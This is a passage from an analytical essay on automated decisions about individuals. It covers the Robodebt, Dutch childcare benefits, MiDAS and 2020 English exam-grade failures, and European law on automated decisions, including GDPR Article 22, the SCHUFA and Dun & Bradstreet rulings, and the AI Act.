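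Real stakes can reverse the result. Bing Bai and colleagues ran a 15-day warehouse experiment with the Chinese company Alibaba, published in 2022. Half of the workers received their lists of goods to collect from a machine and half from a person, although the same rule produced both sets of lists. Workers thought the machine's assignments were fairer by about one standard deviation, a much larger effect than the preference for human judges in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Perhaps they suspected that a person would favour friends. The task was also routine, and nobody was judging the workers' character or health.

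Bai and colleagues found the same preference in online experiments with Americans, so differences between China and the United States don't seem to explain this. Preferences do vary between countries, however. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found a stronger preference for humans in countries with more education and internet use, and a stronger preference for AI where unemployment was low. Countries differ in many other ways, so neither pattern shows what causes the preference.

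Attitudes also change with experience, and the meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* includes no paper published after 2022. Its participants mostly imagined robots, scoring formulas and simple assistants, not programs that could hold a long conversation about their illness. People who use language models every day may come to trust them more, though Dietvorst's results suggest they may trust them less after seeing them fail.

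### An experiment that could decide the question

A benefits agency could separate the two objections without deceiving anyone. Volunteers with real claims would answer written questions, including follow-up questions about their particular circumstances. An official and a language model would then decide every claim independently. Where they agreed, a lottery would determine whose decision took effect, and the agency would tell the claimant the result, the reasons for it and who had decided. Because the outcome would be the same, any difference in reactions would come from the decision-maker or from what claimants believed about it.

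To deal with those beliefs, the agency would tell some claimants how often independent reviewers had found each decision-maker to be wrong. It would also vary whether claimants could answer follow-up questions and whether they received full reasons. Finally, it would offer a fresh decision by an official to everyone who lost, and ask how many weeks they would wait for it. About 800 claimants would be enough to detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the official and the model under the best procedure. Testing each improvement separately would require more claimants.

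If claimants given a full hearing, clear reasons and evidence of accuracy react the same way to the official and the model, then people mostly object to bad procedure. If their reactions still clearly differ, at least some of them object to the machine. The agency would need to repeat the experiment after a year or two of use, because the difference might disappear as people get used to the model. It would also need another test for claims on which the official and the model disagree, which are likely to be the hardest.

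### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

Even this experiment would not show what the agency owes claimants. The undergraduates who spoke after the experimenter had set their target felt better treated, although nothing they said could have changed it. An agency could exploit this by giving Reyes a long, sympathetic interview with a language model and then ignoring the transcript. She might be satisfied, but she still wouldn't have the money the law entitles her to. Chen and colleagues warn that institutions could use empty hearings and false explanations to make people accept unfair decisions. The Nation (2026) makes a similar objection to robot judges, arguing that they compute without deliberating and so can at most give people a feeling of justice.

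Dissatisfaction does not prove that someone has been wronged, since a claimant may resent an accurate refusal from a program that considered everything she said. The arguments from role reversal and answerability do not depend on how anyone feels, so a survey cannot refute them.

Feelings are more relevant to the argument from dignity, which relies partly on the claim that automated judgement humiliates people. This is true of only some people. Some of those Binns and colleagues interviewed found an automated decision undignified, but most of the Philippine applicants who had a choice evidently did not find an AI interview humiliating.

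## Four public failures and what caused them

Between 2005 and 2020, government decisions in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and England caused many thousands of people to lose money, a home or a university place. Inquiries, courts and auditors later identified what had gone wrong. Their findings let us ask whether a human decision, a more accurate decision, better reasons or a freedom to refuse would have protected anyone.

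### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. Australian law bases these payments on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what employers had paid over a whole year. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes how the software divided the reported income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time. If the figures differed, the person received a letter asking for an explanation. Without an adequate one, the system used the averaged figure, and the government demanded repayment on that basis.

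Suppose a student named Priya Nair earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December. She then stops work to study, and until the end of June she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $400 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, people can earn $400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then lose 50 cents for every further dollar. Averaging Nair's $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives her an income of $1,000 in each.

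| January to June | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | $400 | $100 |
| Benefit she received | $400 | $400 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $300 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $3,900 |

Nair reported her income correctly every fortnight and owes nothing, but the scheme would demand $3,900. A 10% penalty, which officials called a recovery fee, could raise the debt to $4,290.

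Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes, and few welfare recipients have such steady pay. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation, summarises an expert's report to the later royal commission. The report found stable incomes among fewer than 3% of people who had earnings while on youth payments, and among 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for half a year and then studied, much like Nair.

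The agency had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Each year its officers picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies, telephoned the people involved and, if necessary, got exact pay records from employers. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Robodebt was sending 20,000 notices a week soon after September 2016. Recipients had to find the pay records themselves, sometimes from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. A whistleblower quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* said the remaining officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

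Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. A trial that year implied that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Senior managers went ahead anyway, and briefings to the minister left out the concerns of front-line staff.

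People who appealed often won. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions. The department corrected the debts of those who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, which could have settled the question, and the decisions were unpublished, so few other recipients could learn of them. In the summer of 2016–17, newspapers reported false debts and a suicide, but ministers attacked the critics. Officials then misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, and his 2017 report was used to defend the scheme for two more years.

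In 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. That November, in a separate case brought by Amato, it conceded that averaging alone could not prove a debt, more than four years after the scheme began. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

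The government promised refunds in 2020 and paid a further $112 million to settle a class action. When Murphy approved that settlement, he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then published thousands of internal documents. These supported a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires officials to have known, or recklessly ignored, that they were acting unlawfully and would probably harm people. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a second settlement, worth up to $475 million in compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). People from whom the government took money can choose a fixed $1,750, and people who never paid can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which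 may bring much more.

SBS (2026) reported that about 125,000 people registered. The fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, but individually assessed payments will start only in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The commission's six referrals to the anti-corruption agency have led to no prosecutions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the six officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency did not refer either official to prosecutors because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

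### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005 the Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest. It paid in advance and checked later. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority took back the whole year's allowance. For example, if childcare cost €10,000 and the allowance covered €9,000, a mother who could document only €900 of her €1,000 share would have to repay the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

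From 2013, a self-learning program helped choose whom to check by scoring applications for the risk of error. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that an official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored high, so the human in the loop had a reason for suspicion but nothing to test it against.

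Much of the worst treatment involved no algorithm. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the allowances of more than 200 families because they used the same childminding agency, without establishing what each family had done. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments. When parents appealed, the authority gave courts incomplete files, and some families lost their homes.

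The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the childminding agency's clients in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer at the tax authority, advised managers that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents, but they set her advice aside. The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept bringing cases, and two journalists and two members of parliament spent years extracting documents from the ministry. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month.

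Early estimates put the number of victims at about 26,000 parents. Almost 70,000 people later applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, but many have waited years for a full assessment of their losses. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality. Public prosecutors declined in January 2021 to bring criminal charges against the authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity. Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law, the remedy that Bovens and Zouridis had recommended for rigid automated systems almost twenty years earlier.

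### Michigan's fraud detector

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared people's claims with their employers' records. According to court papers in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, it could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of that quarter, the same error as Robodebt's but over a shorter period. When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire. If the worker did not answer within ten days, the system made a finding of fraud against them. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work.

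The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a worker accused of taking $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. The state could collect it from wages and tax refunds. Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed to run without human oversight and wrongly flagged 40,000 people.

According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% of those reviewed were wrong. Robert Charette gave fuller numbers in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. He reported that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the software made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff took some part. The cases that reached staff may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure exactly what staff contributed. But with 44% of those findings wrong, having a human in the loop was not enough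 to protect people from false accusations of fraud.

Some workers learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed. Lawyers and a trade union sued, and in 2017 the state agreed to reforms. It refunded about $21 million but resisted also paying damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could sue the state for violating their right to due process. A $20 million settlement followed that October, nine years after MiDAS began. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency awarded a $78 million contract for a new computer system, and its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still listed the replacement as future work.

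### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved, as Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) explains, and for a ranking of the students in each subject. Teachers tend to be generous, so Ofqual used a statistical model to keep national results close to those of earlier years. For a large class in which every student had earlier exam results, it worked roughly like this:

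share of the class receiving a grade = the school's past share + (share predicted for this year's students − share predicted for past students)

Both predictions came from the students' results in earlier exams. Suppose 10% of a school's past students got an A in history. Their earlier results had predicted that 20% would, and this year's students' results predict 25%. The model awards an A to 10 + (25 − 20) = 15% of the class, or three students out of twenty. The student whom the teacher ranked fourth gets a B at best, however good her work is and whatever grade her teacher proposed. In classes of five or fewer, the model used the teachers' grades instead. Small classes were more common in private schools, so their students benefited more often.

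Teachers supplied the ranking but could not change the result for a student who did not fit the school's record. Students could not appeal directly, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual independent experts in the spring, but the two could not agree on a confidentiality clause. In July, a former senior official at the education ministry warned the minister that the model would be unfair to many individuals.

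On 13 August students received their A-level grades, on which university places depend. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or about 280,000, according to Whittaker's *A-level results 2020* (2020), although the share of top grades still rose by 2.4 percentage points. Some of these reductions may have been correct, since TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports that the teachers' grades averaged about half a grade above those of earlier years. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found similar adjustments overall across socio-economic groups, with larger ones for better-off students at the top grades and for poorer students lower down. Nobody can calculate the true error rate, because the exams never took place, but when Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it reproduced only about 60% of the real A-level grades.

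Students demonstrated outside the education ministry, and lawyers prepared challenges. Four days after the results, the government gave way, and every student received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, "whichever was higher" (FE News, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Some had already lost their university places, and many courses were full by the time their grades went up. There was no general compensation scheme. The head of Ofqual resigned, and exams returned in 2022.

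The students won a reversal in four days, while Robodebt's victims needed more than four years. The students all got their results on the same morning, and each could compare the grade with the one a teacher had proposed. Parents, schools and newspapers also supported them. Welfare recipients received their letters one at a time, often felt ashamed and could not tell how the agency had calculated the debt.

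### Would the same rules have done harm by hand?

One way to separate automation from the other causes is to imagine officials applying the same rule with pen and paper.

| Case | Automation | The rule itself | Burden of proof | Officials who would not listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Multiplied the harm | Main cause | Moved to recipients | Kept it going for years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Selected some of the victims | Main cause | Fell on parents | Kept it going for years |
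| MiDAS | A main cause | Harsh penalties, crude averaging | Silence counted as fraud | Delayed repayment |
| Exam grades | Minor | Main cause | Students had almost no way to prove anything | Ignored warnings, then gave way |

In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff also relied on the tax office's figures when people did not respond. A clerk with a calculator can do the averaging. Automation mattered because it reduced the staff time needed to apply the rule. An officer who must telephone each person can raise only a limited number of false debts in a year, and some of those calls would have revealed that the person had worked for only half the year.

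The Dutch case is the weakest example of harm caused by automation. Officials chose the childminding agency, attached the labels and withheld the documents, and judges approved the all-or-nothing rule. The scoring program made discrimination more systematic, which is serious, but parents it never scored could also lose everything. In England, Ofqual could have done the calculation on a spreadsheet, and the harm came from the decision to put stable national results ahead of individual students' work.

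Automation was more to blame in Michigan. Fraud normally requires intent, which someone has to infer from the facts. MiDAS was set up to count a mismatch or an unanswered message as intent. The error rate was far lower, though still terrible, when staff were involved. But the agency had chosen to treat silence as guilt. The same choice caused much of the harm in Australia, because the people least likely to answer were those who had moved house, fallen ill or not understood the letter.

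### What each view would have required

People who think a human must decide would have wanted an official to approve each debt, accusation or grade. In Australia, this would have stopped many false debts if officers had kept their old powers to examine files and question employers. An officer whose only task was to confirm the average would have changed nothing. In the Netherlands, people made decisions at almost every stage, and many officials treated parents as suspects. The answerability that Tasioulas describes was missing because the many people who could have answered for these decisions declined to. In England, teachers' grades were available as a human alternative. Adopting them ended the protests but raised grades sharply and favoured students with generous teachers over those with cautious ones.

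A demand for accuracy would have worked best against Robodebt and MiDAS. Either agency could have checked a few hundred cases against real payslips and counted the mistakes before sending any letters. Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision would have let one claimant challenge the averaging rule on behalf of everyone. It would have done little for the Dutch mother with the missing €100, because the authority could apply its rule to her without any factual error. The rule was disproportionate, and better prediction cannot fix that. Consistency didn't help the English student ranked fourth either, because it was the reason for her grade.

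Giving people reasons and a way to challenge decisions would have helped in all four countries, but Robodebt shows how an agency can defeat both safeguards. Clear notices would have let people like Nair see that the department had spread six months' pay over a year. Michigan's workers needed a notice that reached them before the state took their wages. Yet Australians who appealed won about 29 times without stopping the scheme, and the department wiped Masterton's debt just when the case might have produced a ruling. An individual right to contest decisions therefore has to be backed by a duty on the agency either to apply an adverse ruling to everyone in the same position or to appeal against it. In the Netherlands, challenges failed because the courts heard the parents but for years agreed with the authority.

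Individuals gained almost nothing by refusing. Ignoring a letter from Robodebt or MiDAS triggered the debt or accusation the person might have wanted to resist, and the state could then take their tax refund without their cooperation. The students succeeded by refusing together. Among officials, the whistleblower and Sandra Palmen both spoke out, but each was a lone dissenter whom managers could ignore.

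The objection that officials had no authority to decide this way, set out earlier in the discussion of delegation, is unusually strong against Robodebt. Departmental lawyers had said that averaging would need new legislation. A bill to change people's past entitlements would have met opposition inside and outside parliament, as the royal commission also thought. Following the lawyers' advice in 2015 would have prevented the scheme, or at least led to a public argument about it before anyone received a letter. The same objection would not have protected the Dutch parents, because the highest Dutch court considered their treatment lawful.

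The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it recommended plain explanations, a clear route to review, access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit the decisions. It also recommended that agencies consult front-line staff when they design a program, publish important tribunal rulings, and bring those rulings to the attention of senior officials. If agencies had followed that last recommendation in 2017, the 29 decisions against averaging would have reached people with the power to stop it, although some of those people already had the legal advice from 2014.

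## European law

The Dutch and English failures both happened where European law already restricted automated decisions about individuals. The restriction now in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It is the best-known legal form of a right to a human decision, but institutions have found it easy to avoid for most of its history.

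### From a French ban to a European right

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Article 2 forbade courts to base a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of them. Companies and public authorities could use such a profile to judge conduct, but not as the sole basis for their decision. Article 3 let people find out and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

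The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which each member state had to turn into national law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had warned in 1990 that people would lose influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that human decision-makers might give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and stop taking responsibility. Yet Article 15 covered only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it left out decisions by officials who deferred to the computer.

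The French law imposed a ban on institutions, whereas the Directive required governments to grant each person a right "not to be subject to" certain decisions. Germany still wrote a ban into its law. Britain let people demand in writing that an institution not decide about them by computer alone, which helped only those who knew about the right and acted in time.

Scholars came to regard Article 15 as ineffective. In 2017, Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave described it as seldom enforced, poorly understood and easy to get around. A German case shows its limits. A woman was refused a car loan after a report from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit bureau, and asked how it had calculated her score. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that the weights in the formula were a trade secret. It also held that a score was not an automated decision if a human at the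 bank had to make the final choice.

### What Article 22 covers

The GDPR replaced the Data Protection Directive in May 2018. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions for its Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them "similarly significantly".

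The last condition is fairly easy to meet in the cases that matter most. Refusing Anna Reyes a benefit has a legal effect because it denies her something a statute grants. Refusing a loan may have no legal effect, since nobody has a legal right to borrow, but the regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a decision the article covers. Its other example is the automated rejection of job applicants.

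Most disputes over Article 22 of the GDPR are about whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. The GDPR still applied in Britain when England's exam grades came out in August 2020. Ofqual, the exam regulator, maintained that its model made no automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. But the teachers could not change the grades the model produced.

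European regulators had already issued guidance against token human involvement. Under their guidance, a person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Enforcement has also become more expensive for companies. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

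An institution may still automate a decision under any of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When an automated decision is necessary for a contract or based on explicit consent, Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the CJEU has held that the law must provide the same three rights. It must also require suitable statistical methods and steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

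If Reyes lived in the EU, her agency could not use the contract exception, because a benefit claim is not a contract. Her consent would also be doubtful, since someone who needs the money can hardly refuse. The agency would therefore need a statute. Because the software uses her medical appointments, the stricter rules on health data would also apply. Without her explicit consent, the statute would have to serve a substantial public interest. National law may add further limits. In 2018, the French Constitutional Council ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control.

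Article 22 combines all the main views of what people are owed. Its general rule reflects the view that a human should decide. Consent gives people some freedom to accept or refuse a machine's decision, and the rights to be heard and to contest come from due process. The statistical requirements resemble a modest version of Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision. But once an exception applies, the right to a human decision is reduced to the mildest of its three forms, an appeal to a person afterwards.

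### A prohibition or a right to invoke

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions or only lets people object to them. Supporters of the second reading relied on the words "shall have the right" and on the article's place in a chapter about individual rights. They also pointed to a directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, which expressly prohibits such decisions unless a law authorises them. They took this as evidence that the legislature would have worded Article 22 as a prohibition if it had intended one.

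Lawyers who read Article 22 as a prohibition replied that the exceptions would otherwise make little sense. If a company could automate freely until someone objected, it would not need explicit consent first. They also thought that people could not be expected to object to decisions they knew nothing about.

The CJEU took this side in 2023, holding that Article 22 "lays down a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This matters for someone like Reyes, whose letter did not mention software. On the other reading, the agency could lawfully refuse thousands of claimants overnight and would have to involve a human only for the few who realised what had happened. Under a prohibition, each refusal without a valid exception is unlawful, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint. A prohibition also partly answers Solove and Hartzog's objection that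 individual rights depend on people who may never use them.

### When a credit score is the decision

The 2023 case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms. It would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, calling these trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

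The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She sued, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA, a credit agency, had itself made an automated decision by calculating a borrower's credit score, even though it was the bank that refused the loan. Article 22 of the GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA calculated that probability by automated means, and the score significantly affects the borrower because the bank "draws strongly" on it.

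The court also thought that a narrower reading would leave borrowers unprotected. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment partly addresses the Commission's neglected concern from 1992. Article 22 can now apply even when a bank employee gives the final approval, if that employee nearly always follows the score, because the court also considers how much the score influenced the outcome. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk scores to employers or landlords. It is less certain how far it extends when a single agency both produces the score and acts on it, though the rule against token review would often lead to the same result.

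Even though SCHUFA's score counted as a decision, it could still be lawful under an exception, and the Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided one. The court had serious doubts about the existing provision, which regulated the use of scores but not their creation. Germany has since replaced that provision with Section 37a of its data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a decision by the country's data protection authorities, explains that the section creates an exception to the prohibition. A company that uses it must also have one of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data. Germany has therefore responded to the SCHUFA judgment largely by permitting scores under conditions rather than by requiring people to decide loan applications.

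### What a company has to explain

Article 22 does not mention explanation. The GDPR's preamble does, but a preamble only guides interpretation and creates no rights by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gave people no right to have a particular decision explained. But some lawyers found such a right in Article 15 of the GDPR (unrelated to Article 15 of the old Directive), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

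The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the bureau said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal impossible to understand.

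An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough of an explanation. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city declined, saying the company had met its duty, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK appealed, and a Viennese court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also proposed a list of other scores from the surrounding twelve months so that CK could check the company's account.

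The CJEU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it reached about her. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a form she could understand, and say which of her data it had used. It also had to explain the difference between the good result it had shown her and the bad one it had sent to the phone company. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

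The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which could be true and still leave Ben Osei unaware of the repaid debt on his file. European law partly deals with this by giving people a separate right to see their data. That would show him the debt, but he would have to know to use both rights.

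The court held that trade secrecy does not automatically override the right to an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A judge can check the company's claim without publishing its formula, but someone must first bring a complaint or lawsuit, even if the contract is worth only €10 a month.

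The court reasoned that people have a right to an explanation because they need one to express their view and contest the decision. Citron takes the same position, as do Huang and Grote. This reasoning makes the right to contest central to European law. It also limits the right to an explanation, as courts in Austria and Germany have since decided.

### Explanation only after a refusal

In a judgment of 11 June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man who had asked a credit bureau to explain its scoring. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019 to help decide whether to offer payment by invoice or in instalments, which it could refuse automatically. A lower court thought it enough that the score could influence such decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed and overturned the ruling because the lower court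 had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about him or how it had affected him.

Meanwhile, German courts disagreed about who must prove whether a decision relied on a score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company which pays for scores relies on them, unless someone shows otherwise. Less than three months later, in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the Munich appeal court OLG München required the claimant to set out a decision that rested substantially on the score. The second approach was more typical. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) complained that German civil courts had mostly found new arguments for their old conclusions. She contrasted this with France, where private credit bureaus may not collect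 data on consumers.

The Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing their stored data, the scores it had passed to businesses and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had combined these ratings. An appeal court in Dresden had largely agreed with them. The Federal Court set aside the Dresden court's judgments and sent the cases back.

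*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other if the score actually determined whether a business would deal with someone. SCHUFA can no longer refuse by making a general appeal to trade secrecy, as it could in 2014. The court also criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. But it doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers' own information.

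In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) describes the new standard of proof as a rule of lightning and thunder. If SCHUFA sends a bank a score and the bank refuses the customer soon afterwards, the court presumes that the score caused the refusal. The customer no longer has to obtain internal records that only the bank has. This largely closes the gap the CJEU left when it made the outcome depend on how strongly the bank relied on the score.

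Hubrig nevertheless thinks the rulings have done serious damage. People can demand an explanation of the weights only after they have been refused a loan or a flat, so they cannot examine the system before it harms them. The courts' position follows naturally from the CJEU's reasoning, since someone who has not been refused has no decision to contest. It fits less well with Vredenburgh's argument that people need to know how institutions decide so that they can plan. A couple about to apply for a mortgage have good reason to ask what counts against them. They can see and correct their stored data at any time, which would deal with an error like Osei's, but they may have to wait for a refusal to learn how much each entry matters.

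### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates artificial intelligence mainly as a product, with the strictest duties for uses it calls high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists many of these uses, including evaluating job applicants, creditworthiness and eligibility for essential public benefits.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Records of human review can show whether overseers change many decisions.

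Under Article 14, humans should keep control mainly to prevent harm. It doesn't give Reyes a right to have an official read her file. One official could in principle oversee thousands of claims, watching for patterns and intervening when something looks wrong.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made about them on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. The organisation must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and the decision need not be solely automated.

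The two laws therefore cover different cases. If Reyes's agency were in the EU, they would apply to a refusal roughly as follows:

| How the agency refuses the claim | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned score is too low, and nobody reads the file | Applies | Applies |
| An official signs whatever the score suggests | Probably applies | Applies |
| An official weighs the score against the doctor's letter | Does not apply | Applies |
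| Hand-written rules refuse the claim, and nobody reads the file | Applies | Does not apply |

The last row is there because the AI Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, so an Australian copy of the Act would probably not have covered it. A copy of Article 22 would at least have covered the debts that the system raised when people didn't answer its letters.

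Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It could be said to apply already because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk are among the ones postponed. Until December 2027, a person who wants an explanation has a more secure legal basis in the GDPR.

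### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One part would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that institutions may make such decisions only under the three existing exceptions. This might seem to change only the wording, since the CJEU had already treated the article as a prohibition with exceptions in its 2023 ruling.

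The change to the contract exception would have mattered more. To qualify, an automated decision must currently be necessary for a contract, and regulators interpret "necessary" strictly. Banks lent money before computers existed, so Osei's lender would struggle to show that it cannot process his application without an automated decision. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

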